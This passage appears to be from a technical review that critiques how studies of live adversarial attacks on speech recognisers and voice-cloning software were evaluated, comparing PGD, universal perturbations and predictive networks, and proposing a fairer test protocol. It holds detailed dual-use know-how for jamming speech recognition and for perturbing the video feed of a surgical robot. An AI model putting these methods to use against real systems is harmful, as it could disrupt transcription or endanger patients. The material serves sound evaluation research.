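*VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the predictive network to protect live speech from voice cloning. It also protects the start of the speech, before the network has received enough to produce anything.

Cloning software contains a speaker encoder S, which turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. VSMask tries to make the encoder's output describe someone else. With y as a recording of another speaker, it minimises

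‖S(x + δ) − S(y)‖² − λ‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖²,

with λ = 1. The first term pulls the description towards the other speaker and the second pushes it away from the real one.

The network uses 1.25 seconds of speech to produce 0.4 seconds of perturbation, with a delay of 0.4 seconds. The first 1.65 seconds would therefore be unprotected, which matters because a cloner can work from a short clip. VSMask covers this gap with a universal perturbation, which Wang and colleagues compute in advance by running PGD over many short clips of the same speaker. They need white-box access to the cloning software and a separate network for each speaker, which takes under five minutes to train. During live use, the network runs in about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and converting between sound and spectrograms takes about 200 milliseconds more.

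They compared VSMask with offline PGD, random noise and a universal perturbation repeated throughout the recording. They used one cloning system to make 100 clones of each of 60 speakers, then checked whether a speaker recogniser accepted them. The recogniser accepts a clone if its similarity score is above 0.25. The ranges below cover four combinations of male and female voices.

| Protection | Clones accepted | Average similarity score |
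|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0–93.2% | 0.55–0.61 |
| Random noise | 81.5–89.0% | 0.47–0.54 |
| Repeated universal perturbation | 8.6–12.5% | 0.16–0.20 |
| VSMask | 0% | 0.06–0.10 |
| Offline PGD, 1,500 steps | 0% | 0.05–0.09 |

VSMask and offline PGD both reduce the number of accepted clones to zero, so they tie on that measure. Offline PGD has slightly better similarity scores in all four combinations. A stricter test, such as one with a smaller bound, would show the difference better.

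The repeated perturbation did worse than VSMask even though its bound was 20% larger. It repeated the 1.65-second pattern that VSMask uses at the start, which Wang and colleagues had optimised for short clips, so a universal perturbation optimised for whole recordings might have done better. Wang and colleagues did not test online PGD, so the comparison doesn't show how well a sliding window alone would work.

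A live attack can come this close to offline PGD partly because a speaker's voice, unlike the words spoken, barely changes from one second to the next. The same network design would probably not come as close against a speech recogniser.

Wang and colleagues also tested VSMask in a quiet room, where a laptop half a metre from the speaker played the perturbation and a phone recorded from a metre away. With the perturbation at 50 decibels and the speech at about 75, no clone passed. When they used perturbations made for one cloning system against another, up to 15.2% of clones passed, so the protection depends partly on knowing which software the cloner uses.

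### Adding a forecast of the next words

A language model can predict words much more easily than a network can predict a waveform. Xie and colleagues use this to give a predictive attack more to work with. Their attack, called Semantic Gambit, listens to the first one to four seconds of speech and then produces a single three-second perturbation:

1. The target recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, transcribes the speech so far.
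2. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many as three seconds of speech contain.
3. A generator network receives the audio features of the past speech and the combined text, spelled out letter by letter.
4. Attention layers in the generator relate the sound to the text. A second stage compresses the result and turns it into a waveform, which the attack scales to an SNR of 20 dB.

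As in the attack by Chiquier and colleagues, training changes only the generator and raises the recogniser's CTC loss on the whole recording.

The trained live attacks have quite different schedules:

| Attack | Speech it uses | Delay | Perturbation it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Everything so far | 0.01 s | Decisions for the next 0.01 s, repeatedly |
| Chiquier and colleagues | Last 2 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s, repeatedly |
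| Wang and colleagues | Last 1.25 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s, repeatedly |
| Xie and colleagues | First 1 to 4 s | 0, 0.5 or 1 s | 3 s, once |

The language model makes its forecast only from words already spoken, so a live attack can use it. The model learned English from far more text than the generator's 100 hours of training speech contain, so its forecast should help the generator estimate what is likely to come next.

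To find out how much the text contributes, Xie and colleagues trained the same generator with the text set to zero. With no delay, the average word error rate was 15.6% without the text and 27.9% with it. They also trained a version that received the recogniser's transcript of the next three seconds of speech instead of the forecast. The version with the forecast did better in nine of the twelve combinations of listening time and delay, which suggests that the gain does not come from accurate prediction.

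Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from text but doesn't need an accurate forecast. Their main comparisons can't show that it needs a forecast at all, because the version without text lacks both the forecast and the transcript of past speech. Training a generator on the past transcript alone would separate their effects. It would also show whether the attack can work without the language model, which takes up nearly all of its computing time. The researchers used one fixed random seed for training, so repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much of the difference between versions is due to chance.

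## Judging online PGD as the baseline to beat

Chiquier and colleagues built online PGD as a baseline for their predictive network, and their paper's headline result is that the network beats it by a large margin. The significance of that result depends on how strong a baseline online PGD is.

They trained the network on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, validated it on the development set and measured error rates on the test set. The main target was an open-source DeepSpeech model, and both attacks had access to its weights. The bound was 0.008 times the speech's peak, except for some louder noise added for comparison. They also ran the attacks on Wav2Vec2, a newer recogniser, without retraining the network for it. All figures in the table are percentages.

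| Added sound | Bound (× peak) | DeepSpeech WER | DeepSpeech CER | Wav2Vec2 WER | Wav2Vec2 CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 0.008 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 47.1 | 23.3 | 70.3 | 15.9 |
| Online PGD | 0.008 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 44.4 | 10.1 |
| Predictive network | 0.008 | 80.2 | 51.4 | 28.0 | 6.4 |
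| Offline PGD | 0.008 | 100.9 | 68.4 | 94.5 | 21.6 |

On DeepSpeech, noise at the same amplitude added 1.5 percentage points to the word error rate (WER), online PGD added 9.2 and the network added 68.9. Online PGD therefore does more than add noise, but comparing the two at equal amplitude overstates the difference. Uniform noise is spread evenly between −ε and ε, so it has a third of the energy of a perturbation that sits at the bound on every sample. Interpolating between the published noise levels suggests that noise with the same energy as such a perturbation would give a WER of roughly 15%. Using the gradients of past speech may therefore add only five or six points more than noise of equal energy.

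### Where "3.9 times" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, the network jams DeepSpeech 3.9 times more than "baselines" by word error rate and 6.6 times more by character error rate. The abstract on the conference's website identifies the baseline as online PGD, and the table's figures for online PGD give the same ratios (80.2 / 20.5 ≈ 3.9 and 51.4 / 7.8 ≈ 6.6). The project page still gives 4.17 and 7.27, which don't match the table.

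The ratio includes mistakes that DeepSpeech makes without any attack. Subtracting the clean error rate from both figures gives 68.9 / 9.2, or 7.5 times as many added errors. This makes the network look even better, but the small denominator makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in online PGD's error rate. The lead in percentage points is safer to quote. If a better version of online PGD reached an error rate of 25.5%, the ratio of added errors would fall from 7.5 to 4.9, while the network's lead would only shrink from 59.7 points to 54.7.

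### Free computing time and the wrong sound

Chiquier and colleagues call the comparison "unfair" to their network because PGD takes more than a hundred times as long to run. They still let PGD finish all ten steps, although by their own timing only about one step would fit into the half-second delay.

The extra steps may not have helped, because they refine the perturbation for speech that is already over. A single full-size step puts nearly every sample at the bound, so the perturbation has nearly as much energy as the bound allows. If a stale perturbation works mainly through its energy, one step could do about as well as ten. A small experiment running online PGD with one, three and ten steps would show whether the extra steps helped and whether the free computing time was a real advantage.

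The comparison is also unfair to online PGD for a more basic reason. The network was trained for two days to learn which sounds damage the speech that comes next, while online PGD maximises the loss only on one window of past speech. Chiquier and colleagues also tuned the network more. They tried three delays for it and kept the best, but reused the offline attack's settings for online PGD.

An evaluator could give PGD some of the network's advantages without training a network, for example by averaging its gradients over several earlier windows. In image research, this sort of help can change a ranking. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) examined attacks that randomly alter the input and average the resulting gradients. Simple baselines given the same alterations and the same number of backward passes did better than the newer methods.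 The newer methods' gains had apparently come from the averaging, not from the ideas they were meant to demonstrate.

Even so, small fixes to online PGD seem unlikely to close a 60-point gap. The DeepSpeech result is good evidence that training for future speech works better than reusing a perturbation made for past speech, but it doesn't show whether the network needs the speech as input.

### Unequal access to Wav2Vec2

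On Wav2Vec2 the order reverses, with online PGD at 44.4% and the network at 28.0%. But PGD used Wav2Vec2's own gradients, while the network was trained only against DeepSpeech, so the two attacks differed in their access to the model as well as in method.

Chiquier and colleagues could have separated the effect of the attack method from the effect of access to Wav2Vec2 by retraining the network on Wav2Vec2, or by computing online PGD on DeepSpeech and testing the perturbations on Wav2Vec2. Without either test, online PGD's 44.4% doesn't show that it is the better attack on Wav2Vec2. The network's 28.0% is impressive for an attack without access to the model, since noise of the same amplitude left Wav2Vec2 almost unaffected.

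The column does show how much online PGD's strength depends on the target. The attack added 40.6 points on Wav2Vec2 and 9.2 on DeepSpeech, with the same bound and full access to both. Wav2Vec2 is much more accurate on clean speech, so its clean score did not predict this weakness. The 3.9-times figure is therefore specific to DeepSpeech, and someone testing another recogniser should run online PGD again instead of assuming that the attack is weak.

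The Wav2Vec2 error rates also look odd. In all three attack rows, the WER is almost exactly 4.4 times the CER, even though the WER ranges from 28.0% to 94.5%. On DeepSpeech the ratio varies from 2.6 for online PGD to 1.5 for offline PGD, as expected, because stronger attacks garble more letters in each word. Words in LibriSpeech average about 4.4 letters, so the constant ratio would arise if the scoring code divided the same error count by the number of words to get the WER and by the number of letters to get the CER.

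If those were word errors, the WERs are right and the CERs are too low. If they were letter errors, the WERs are too high. The attacks rank the same either way, but the 44.4% and 28.0% are less certain than the DeepSpeech figures until someone reruns the scoring.

### The missing universal perturbation

The table has no universal perturbation, although researchers had published universal attacks on speech recognisers by 2019. Chiquier and colleagues object that an eavesdropper can subtract a fixed sound. That is a reason to prefer a different attack in practice, but a weak reason to leave universal perturbations out of a comparison on a recogniser with no defence.

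Their speaker-swap test indicates how well a universal perturbation might have done. They took perturbations the network had made for one speaker and added them to another speaker's recordings, repeating any that were too short and trimming any that were too long. The WER fell from 80.2% to 35.0% and the CER from 51.4% to 19.9%.

A swapped perturbation contains no information about the speech it is added to. It still raised WER by 23.7 points over the clean rate, about a third of the increase from matched perturbations and more than twice the increase from online PGD. On DeepSpeech, an attacker would therefore have done better to replay the network's output for another speaker than to run PGD on the target's last two seconds of speech.

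The 35.0% is also a rough minimum for what a universal perturbation could achieve. It is an average over many perturbations, each applied to someone else's speech. If an evaluator tested every perturbation on every recording, at least one would score as well as the average, and that one would be a universal perturbation even though it was not optimised as one. The minimum is rough because the test paired speakers instead of trying every combination. Also, if the swapped perturbations kept their original loudness, some would have been over the bound for quieter speakers and others under it for louder ones.

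The transcripts printed in the paper also support this. In the three full examples, DeepSpeech's output adds the word "with" seven times where nobody said it, in phrases such as "with lights" and "with flighted". A fourth example has "with flightend". The speakers and sentences all differ, so the network seems to have found a sound that DeepSpeech transcribes as "with" and to play it over whatever people say. Chiquier and colleagues note that the perturbations resemble speech formants, the strong frequency bands that distinguish vowels. Four chosen examples can't show how common this is, but anyone with the released models could count the inserted words over the whole test set.

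Some of the network's success depends on the input, because the matched perturbations scored 45.2 points higher than the swapped ones. The useful information may be simple, such as vocal pitch, talking speed or the timing of pauses. A well-optimised universal perturbation would probably score above 35.0%, so the input would contribute less than 45.2 points.

### A test that includes one

Xie and colleagues included a universal perturbation in their tests of Semantic Gambit, their language-model attack, and re-implemented Chiquier and colleagues' network to represent the best earlier attack on live transcription. They did not test online PGD, and neither did Wang and colleagues, who consider PGD impractical for real-time use.

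The target was the large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, and every attack had to keep to an SNR of 20 dB. The attacker listened to the first one to four seconds of a recording, waited zero, half a second or one second, played a perturbation for three seconds, and left the rest unchanged. This gave 12 combinations of listening time and delay, each tested on between 859 and 1,850 LibriSpeech recordings. The number varied because longer settings need longer recordings.

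The next table gives the WER over the whole recording, in percent. The WER on clean audio was about 2% throughout. "Audio only" is Semantic Gambit's generator with the text set to zero.

| Listening | Delay | Attack starts at | Universal | Re-implemented network | Audio only | Semantic Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 s | 1 s | 17.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 35.6 |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 14.9 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
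| 1 s | 1 s | 2 s | 17.2 | 5.3 | 14.5 | 18.9 |
| 2 s | 0 s | 2 s | 14.5 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 32.7 |
| 2 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 10.5 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 20.3 |
| 2 s | 1 s | 3 s | 10.6 | 3.2 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 s | 0 s | 3 s | 13.1 | 4.3 | 14.8 | 22.7 |
| 3 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 18.5 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| 3 s | 1 s | 4 s | 10.0 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 4 s | 0 s | 4 s | 10.1 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| 4 s | 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 11.9 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
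| 4 s | 1 s | 5 s | 11.2 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| Average | | | 13.3 | 5.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The universal perturbation beat the re-implemented network in all 12 settings. Taken at face value, this result would mean that an attack that ignores the speaker works better than one that uses the speaker's audio.

A predictive attack network can learn to ignore its input and always play the same sound, so a well-trained one should be able to come close to the best universal perturbation, and then improve on it by using the input. When a network does much worse, the likely cause is its design or training rather than a general weakness of predictive attacks.

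Xie and colleagues say they made two changes to the original network. They limited the perturbation by SNR instead of by its largest sample, and they trained the network against Wav2Vec 2.0 instead of DeepSpeech. Their test also changed the schedule, requiring the re-implementation to produce three seconds of sound at once instead of half a second at a time. Even with no delay, its information was three seconds old by the end of each three-second stretch, compared with at most one second on the original schedule.

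The training settings may have been poorly suited to the new task. Xie and colleagues kept the original four passes through the data and starting learning rate of 0.00015, although the target and the length of the output had changed. The universal perturbation was trained for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.005. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since one applies to a network's weights and the other to a waveform, but each has to suit its attack.

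There are signs that some training runs failed. With two seconds of listening and no delay, the re-implemented network raised the WER only from 2.02% on clean speech to 2.16%, about as much as white noise did. Chiquier and colleagues' original network raised the WER of a Wav2Vec2 model from 3.8% to 28.0% without training on that model. Part of the difference comes from coverage. In a ten-second recording, the original network perturbs the last 7.5 seconds, 2.5 times as much as the three seconds the re-implementation perturbs. But it added 24.2 points to the WER, more than six times the re-implementation's average of 3.8. The bounds and the versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 also differ, so this doesn't prove that training failed, but it is a good reason not to treat the re-implementation's 5.8% as the strength of the published attack.

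Cinà and colleagues warn that researchers often re-implement attacks without checking that the new versions behave like the originals. While benchmarking image attacks, they found five programming errors in existing code. For the speech network, the natural check would be to run the re-implementation on DeepSpeech with the original schedule and bound. It should score close to 80.2%.

### How far to trust the differences

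The table happens to show how repeatable the results are. Listening for one second and then waiting one second puts the perturbation in the same place as listening for two seconds and not waiting. Both settings also use the same test recordings, because both need recordings of at least five seconds. A universal perturbation doesn't use what the attacker hears, so the two settings are identical for that attack, yet it scored 17.2% in one and 14.5% in the other. Its scores also differ between equivalent settings when the attack starts at three seconds (10.6% and 13.1%), but nearly agree at four seconds.

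This is probably because Xie and colleagues optimised the perturbation separately for each setting and some runs turned out better than others. PGD, which needs no training, differed by less than 0.2 points within each pair. Differences of two or three points between trained attacks are therefore too small to interpret from a single run. Xie and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for three of the attacks, but these cover variation between recordings, not between training runs.

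Most of the universal perturbation's wins over the re-implemented network were much larger than three points. Its results were closer to those of the audio-only generator, which won in nine of the 12 settings, three times by less than two points. The generator's average lead was 2.3 points, a surprisingly small gain from using audio without text. Semantic Gambit beat the universal perturbation in all 12 settings, by 8.0 points on average, although the margin was under three points in four of them.

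Xie and colleagues describe their best result as a three-fold increase over the best earlier live attack (35.6 / 12.2 = 2.9). Against the universal perturbation, the ratio is 2.1 in the same setting and 1.6 for the averages over all settings. As with "3.9 times", much of the claimed increase comes from the choice of baseline.

The paper is also unclear about how much of each recording the universal perturbation covered. The table's caption gives a three-second target window, but the appendix describes repeating the three-second pattern to match "the target utterance length". If that means the whole recording, the universal perturbation had far more speech to disrupt than the other attacks did, and its wins over the re-implemented network are weak evidence. If it means the three-second window, the test removed the perturbation's main practical advantage, which is that a real attacker could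 play it from the first word. Xie and colleagues plan to release their code once their funder approves, which should settle the question.

### When a universal perturbation is the weaker baseline

A universal perturbation isn't always harder to beat than PGD. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks three neural networks that control a surgical robot from camera images. The attacker intercepts the video on the network connection and alters it before it reaches the robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam from a soft model of tissue and put it in a container.

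They compared a universal perturbation, PGD on each image, and a trained generator that produces a perturbation in one pass. The table shows how many of ten robot trials succeeded with each of the three control networks when the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. Similarity is a standard measure of how closely the attacked image resembles the original, and identical images score 1.

| Attack | Successful trials out of 10 | Time per image | Image similarity |
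|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 9, 7 | – | – |
| Random noise | 9, 8, 6 | 0.1 ms | 0.96–0.97 |
| Universal perturbation | 6, 5, 0 | 0.1 ms | 0.94–0.95 |
| PGD | 0, 0, 0 | 84 ms to 4.6 s | 0.96–0.97 |
| Trained generator | 0, 0, 0 | 4–8 ms | 0.68–0.81 |

PGD beat the universal perturbation on two of the three networks and tied with it on the third. But PGD could use the current image, and an attacker in a room with a live speaker never has the equivalent input. PGD also took several seconds per image, which was too slow for live video unless the robot waited. The generator was fast enough and did as much damage as PGD, but it had no hard limit on the size of its changes and altered the images far more visibly. Their tie is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare under the same bound.

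This study reports each attack's running time and image similarity next to its success rate, so a reader can spot both problems. Chiquier and colleagues' table does the same for running time, but no study described here tests a universal perturbation, online PGD and a predictive network under the same conditions on live speech.

### A fair live comparison

Nobody needs new methods to run one. A comparison on a single recogniser could go like this:

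1. Give every attack the weights of the same recogniser. For a black-box test, prepare every attack on the same substitute. Xie and colleagues did this when they moved perturbations made for Wav2Vec 2.0 to HuBERT, a related recogniser. Semantic Gambit averaged a WER of 11.3% there and the universal perturbation 8.5%. On Whisper, whose design is quite different, neither had much effect, so the choice of substitute can decide whether a black-box test has anything to compare.
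2. Train the universal perturbation and the predictive network on the same recordings. Tune each one separately on development data and repeat the training with at least three random seeds. For a network from an earlier paper, reproduce its published score first.
3. Tune online PGD as carefully as its rivals. Vary the number of steps, the step size, the length of the window and the part of the perturbation that plays, and try averaging gradients over several windows. Choose the settings by the errors they cause in later speech, not by the loss on the old window.
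4. Use one bound for all attacks, set from past speech only. Measure the SNR over the speech each attack actually perturbed, and match the noise control by energy as well as by amplitude.
5. Charge each attack for its computing time on the same machine. For online PGD, report one result with only the steps that fit into the delay and another with unlimited time. The difference is the price of its slowness, which Chiquier and colleagues could only describe in words.
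6. Use the same delay for every attack that listens, then add a run in which each attack starts as early as it can. The universal perturbation can start at once. Score the whole recording and the perturbed part separately, since clean speech dilutes the result. In one of the HuBERT tests, the WER was 19.1% over whole recordings, while the median within the perturbed three seconds was 55.6%.
7. Swap the perturbations between recordings for online PGD as well as for the network. If online PGD does as well on a stranger's speech as on the target's, its gradients are contributing nothing specific to the speaker.

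The speaker-swap result suggests that online PGD would do worse than the universal perturbation on DeepSpeech. If so, a new live attack on DeepSpeech would have to beat the universal perturbation to show that listening helps. On Wav2Vec2, online PGD scored 44.4% and could still be the harder baseline to beat.

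## Judging offline PGD as the upper limit

Chiquier and colleagues ran offline PGD to show "what the best attack could be" if the attacker knew the rest of the sentence, and Xie and colleagues call it a ceiling for gradient-based attacks. In both studies, though, a live attack sometimes beat offline PGD, by as much as 19 percentage points. If offline PGD were a true upper limit, no live attack would beat it, and the gap between them would measure how much the attacker loses by not knowing the future.

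### The best offline attack and one run of PGD

Suppose a causal attack G listens to the start of a recording x and produces a perturbation G(x) within the bound. An offline attacker has the whole recording, including the part G listened to, so they could run G themselves and add the same perturbation. They don't have to use what they know about the future. If W is the number of word errors, then

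max over allowed δ of W(x + δ) ≥ W(x + G(x)).

This holds for every recording, so it also holds for the WER over a test set. It applies to every causal attack, including one with a language model, because the offline attacker can run the same language model on the same words. Both attackers must target the same recogniser under the same bound, and the offline attacker must be able to change at least the same stretch of audio.

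Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty call this kind of argument information relaxation. As *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains, any workable strategy gives a lower bound on the best achievable result, and letting the decision-maker see the future gives an upper bound. But the upper bound comes from the best possible decisions with that knowledge, and PGD doesn't guarantee those. What we actually know is

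one PGD run ≤ best offline attack, and best causal attack ≤ best offline attack.

Neither inequality tells us whether one PGD run is stronger or weaker than the best causal attack.

In the earlier example with two variables, PGD started from zero and got stuck at a loss of 0.31, although it could compute every gradient. An attacker who knew nothing about the input and always chose (1, −1) would have reached the maximum of 3.

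When a less informed attack outperforms a better informed one, the better informed attack has missed a perturbation it could have used. Athalye and colleagues reason the same way when they treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a sign of hidden gradients.

### DeepSpeech behind a denoiser

Chiquier and colleagues tested three defences for DeepSpeech: a language model, adversarial training and a denoiser. The table gives the WER in percent.

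| Target | No attack | Online PGD | Predictive network | Offline PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3 | 20.5 | 80.2 | 100.9 |
| With a language model | 9.6 | 17.2 | 87.6 | 100.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 18.7 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 82.8 |
| Behind a denoiser | 12.1 | 27.7 | 47.0 | 28.0 |

The first three rows have the expected order, with offline PGD on top, but that doesn't show that its scores are the highest possible. Adversarial training used batches of half clean speech and half speech attacked with three steps of PGD, and stopped once offline PGD's WER had fallen from 100.9% to 82.8%. Because the model was trained on a shorter version of the attack used in the test, a different offline attack might well exceed 82.8%.

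With the denoiser, offline PGD scored 19 points lower than the predictive network, even though it ran for 30 steps instead of ten. Its character error rate was also lower, at 12.0% compared with 24.5% for the network. The network was at a disadvantage, too, because it leaves the first 2.5 seconds of speech untouched.

Chiquier and colleagues conclude that modern denoisers are very effective at removing PGD attacks, which is fair for the PGD attacks they ran. But an offline attacker could also have played the network's perturbations, so the best offline attack on this system reaches at least 47.0%. Anyone who tested the denoiser only with offline PGD would have overestimated its robustness by at least 19 points.

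Offline PGD also beat online PGD by only 0.3 points here, compared with 80 points on undefended DeepSpeech. It evidently gained almost nothing from computing the perturbation on the speech being attacked rather than on speech that had already passed. Both attacks did more than add noise, though, since random noise at 12.5 times the amplitude left the WER at 12.2%.

### A forecast that beats the facts

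Semantic Gambit, the live attack that uses a language model, beat Xie and colleagues' offline PGD in 11 of 12 settings, although PGD had the complete recording and the correct transcript and could change the same three seconds. The gap was widest in a setting where Semantic Gambit reached 35.6% and PGD reached 17.0%.

For PGD, only the start of the window matters, so the 12 settings amount to nine different windows. The next table gives the highest WER that Semantic Gambit reached in each, and the highest for any of the four generator designs that Xie and colleagues tried. All four designs use only past sound and a forecast of the coming words.

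| Window starts at | Offline PGD | Semantic Gambit | Best of four generator designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 1.5 s | 15.6 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 2 s | 14.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 2.5 s | 13.8 | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| 3 s | 13.2 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| 3.5 s | 12.7 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| 4 s | 12.2 | 20.6 | 21.5 |
| 4.5 s | 12.1 | 19.1 | 24.7 |
| 5 s | 11.6 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

In every window, the best of the four causal attacks reached a WER at least 1.6 times that of offline PGD. Choosing the best design after the test is valid here because each perturbation meets the bound, so the best possible offline attack must do at least as well. The same choice would overstate how well a live attack performs.

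Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the predicted words compensating for the sound the attacker can't hear. That may explain why Semantic Gambit beats the same generator without text, but it can't explain why Semantic Gambit beats PGD, which already had the real sound and the real words.

The attacks with less information point the same way. The generator without text beat PGD in eight of the 12 settings, so predicted words weren't needed. The universal perturbation, which uses nothing about the recording, beat PGD in three settings and nearly matched it on average, at 13.3% against 13.5%. (If the universal perturbation covered more than the three-second window, which the paper leaves unclear, PGD couldn't have copied it and those three wins prove nothing. The generators' perturbations certainly stayed inside the window.)

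### How low 17% is

Other researchers' offline attacks did far more damage with less energy. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked a large Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on the same pretraining and fine-tuning data as Xie and colleagues' target. At an average SNR of 30 dB, a tenth of the energy allowed at 20 dB, the WER reached at least 100%. The attack was targeted, with 88% word-level success in producing the chosen sentences. It ran for 10,000 steps on each of 85 recordings.

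Those perturbations covered whole recordings of three to seven seconds, so the comparison needs an adjustment. In a nine-second recording, a three-second window holds about a third of the words. If all the words in the window were transcribed wrongly, the WER would be about 33%, or more with insertions. By that rough measure, Semantic Gambit, at 35.6%, corrupted nearly all the words in the window, and PGD, at 17.0%, corrupted about half.

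The gap is large even compared with attacks that lacked access to the target. In their comparison of recognisers, Olivier and Raj computed PGD perturbations on a smaller Wav2Vec 2.0 model and applied them to a large one at 25 dB, which gave a WER of 45.9%. Xie and colleagues got about 15%, a third of that, with the target's own gradients and about three times the energy.

On other recognisers, untargeted PGD usually causes very high error rates at these levels. *DistriBlock* (2023), a study of detecting attacked audio, uses the same formula for the bound and reports a WER above 50% at 25 dB on every model tested. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), PGD at 25 dB raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2 to 100%.

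### Do the bounds match?

A live attack could also beat offline PGD by being louder. In the DeepSpeech tests, every attack in the table had a perturbation bound of 0.008 times the speech's peak. If the live attacks took that peak from their own two-second window, their bound could be smaller than offline PGD's but not larger.

Xie and colleagues limited PGD to ε = ‖x‖₂/10 (20 dB), where x is the speech in the window. The generator's output stayed within 0.15 dB of the same level. That is a difference of less than 2% in amplitude, which is far too small to double the WER.

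PGD's perturbation could still have been quieter than allowed, because it may end inside the bound, while the generator's always reaches it. This is unlikely to matter much, because PGD took 40 steps of length 0.2ε, and its perturbation would reach the bound after 25 even if every step were at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones.

The paper describes ε as a bound on the RMS value, but the formula uses the ℓ2 norm, which is 219 times larger for a window of 48,000 samples. If the code limited the norm to a value meant for the RMS, PGD's perturbation would have been 47 dB too quiet and would probably have had almost no effect. The 17.0% is therefore evidence against this mistake. A measured SNR for PGD would show whether the code has it, but the paper gives one only for the generator's output.

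### Steps, restarts and the search

Forty steps of 0.2ε can travel 8ε, so PGD could move far enough to cross the bound. But the steps were coarse, because each step can turn a full-size perturbation by about 11 degrees and the step size never shrinks. An error of 11 degrees would reduce the gain by only 2% if the loss were linear, but it could reduce it much more if the loss were sharply curved.

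Xie and colleagues mention no random starts or restarts for PGD. Their generator's search was much longer, with about 28,500 training steps on four recordings each. By the test, it had learned which sounds tend to cause errors in this recogniser, while PGD started from scratch on every recording.

The evidence that more steps and restarts make PGD stronger is mixed. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a study of image classifiers, PGD with a fixed step size tends to fall into cycles, and random restarts improve the result only marginally. PGD with a check for cycles also often beat the adaptive APGD. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes a defence that lowered the word error rate under PGD from 85.6% to 39.2% at one bound, and raising the number of iterations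 to 250 or 500 changed little. A plateau like that could mean that the defence works or that PGD is stuck, and we can't tell which by running PGD for longer.

The type of recogniser may matter more. Olivier and Raj found that PGD was less effective against transformers, the type of network used in Wav2Vec 2.0, than against older recurrent recognisers. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack worked better on transformers than PGD did. With up to 5,000 steps, it made a large Wav2Vec 2.0 model output the chosen sentence for all 100 test recordings, at an SNR of 32 dB. A low PGD score on a transformer may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness.

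An evaluator should also check that the recogniser isn't in training mode, which randomly switches off parts of the network (dropout). Olivier and colleagues left dropout on because it helped their perturbations transfer to other models, but the loss on the attacked model reached its goal much faster without it.

### When a higher loss means fewer errors

PGD maximised the CTC loss, but a perturbation with a higher CTC loss can cause fewer word errors. Suppose a recording has twenty words, treated as independent. One perturbation lowers the probability of a single word to e⁻⁶⁰ and leaves the rest unchanged. Another lowers the probability of ten words to e⁻³ each, or about 5%, and the recogniser gets all ten wrong. The loss is about 60 for the first perturbation and 30 for the second, so maximising the loss favours the first, even though its WER is 5% and the second's is 50%.

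The ℓ2 bound makes this worse, because PGD can put most of the energy into one syllable. The generator was trained on the same loss, but it has no information about where the next syllables will fall, so it has to spread its energy across the window, which may ruin more words. If so, PGD did worse partly because it had that information. This is speculation, but anyone with the saved perturbations could check it by plotting their energy over time.

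Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, point out that nobody has shown that raising the CTC loss must raise the WER. They propose maximising

P(s(y) − s(ŷ) < γ) · W(ŷ, y),

where s is the recogniser's score for a transcript, y is the correct transcript, ŷ is a wrong one, γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and W is here the word error rate between the two transcripts. The first factor approaches 1 as the wrong transcript overtakes the correct one. It can't go higher, so the attack gains little by making a lost word even less likely.

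On a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, Houdini caused 2.3 times the WER of a CTC attack at the smallest bound tested. Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" as the wrong transcript for every recording, so the two attacks differed in more than the shape of the loss. Still, a factor of 2.3 is enough to account for the gap between PGD and Semantic Gambit.

### Gradients through the denoiser

For the denoiser, the natural suspicion is that it blocks the gradient. The network comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Listening to Sounds of Silence for Speech Denoising*. It works in three stages:

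1. One network gives each thirtieth of a second a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain only noise.
2. A second network uses the likely pauses to estimate the noise throughout the recording.
3. A third network produces a mask, which multiplies the recording's spectrogram to remove the noise.

None of these stages has a hard cut-off that would stop back-propagation. Xu and colleagues trained the whole chain by gradient descent. Chiquier and colleagues also retrained their predictive network through the denoiser, which required gradients from the recogniser back to the perturbation. The result was 47.0%, so those gradients contained useful information.

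The predictive network's training averaged gradients over 100 hours of speech, while PGD had to follow the gradient on one recording at a time. On a single recording, the gradient may change abruptly as the perturbation grows, for example when the denoiser starts to treat part of it as noise. Averaging would smooth out these changes. PGD could also average the gradient, over several slightly altered copies of the recording before each step.

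### Starting PGD from the causal attack

An evaluator can find out how much PGD missed by giving it the causal attack's answer as a starting point:

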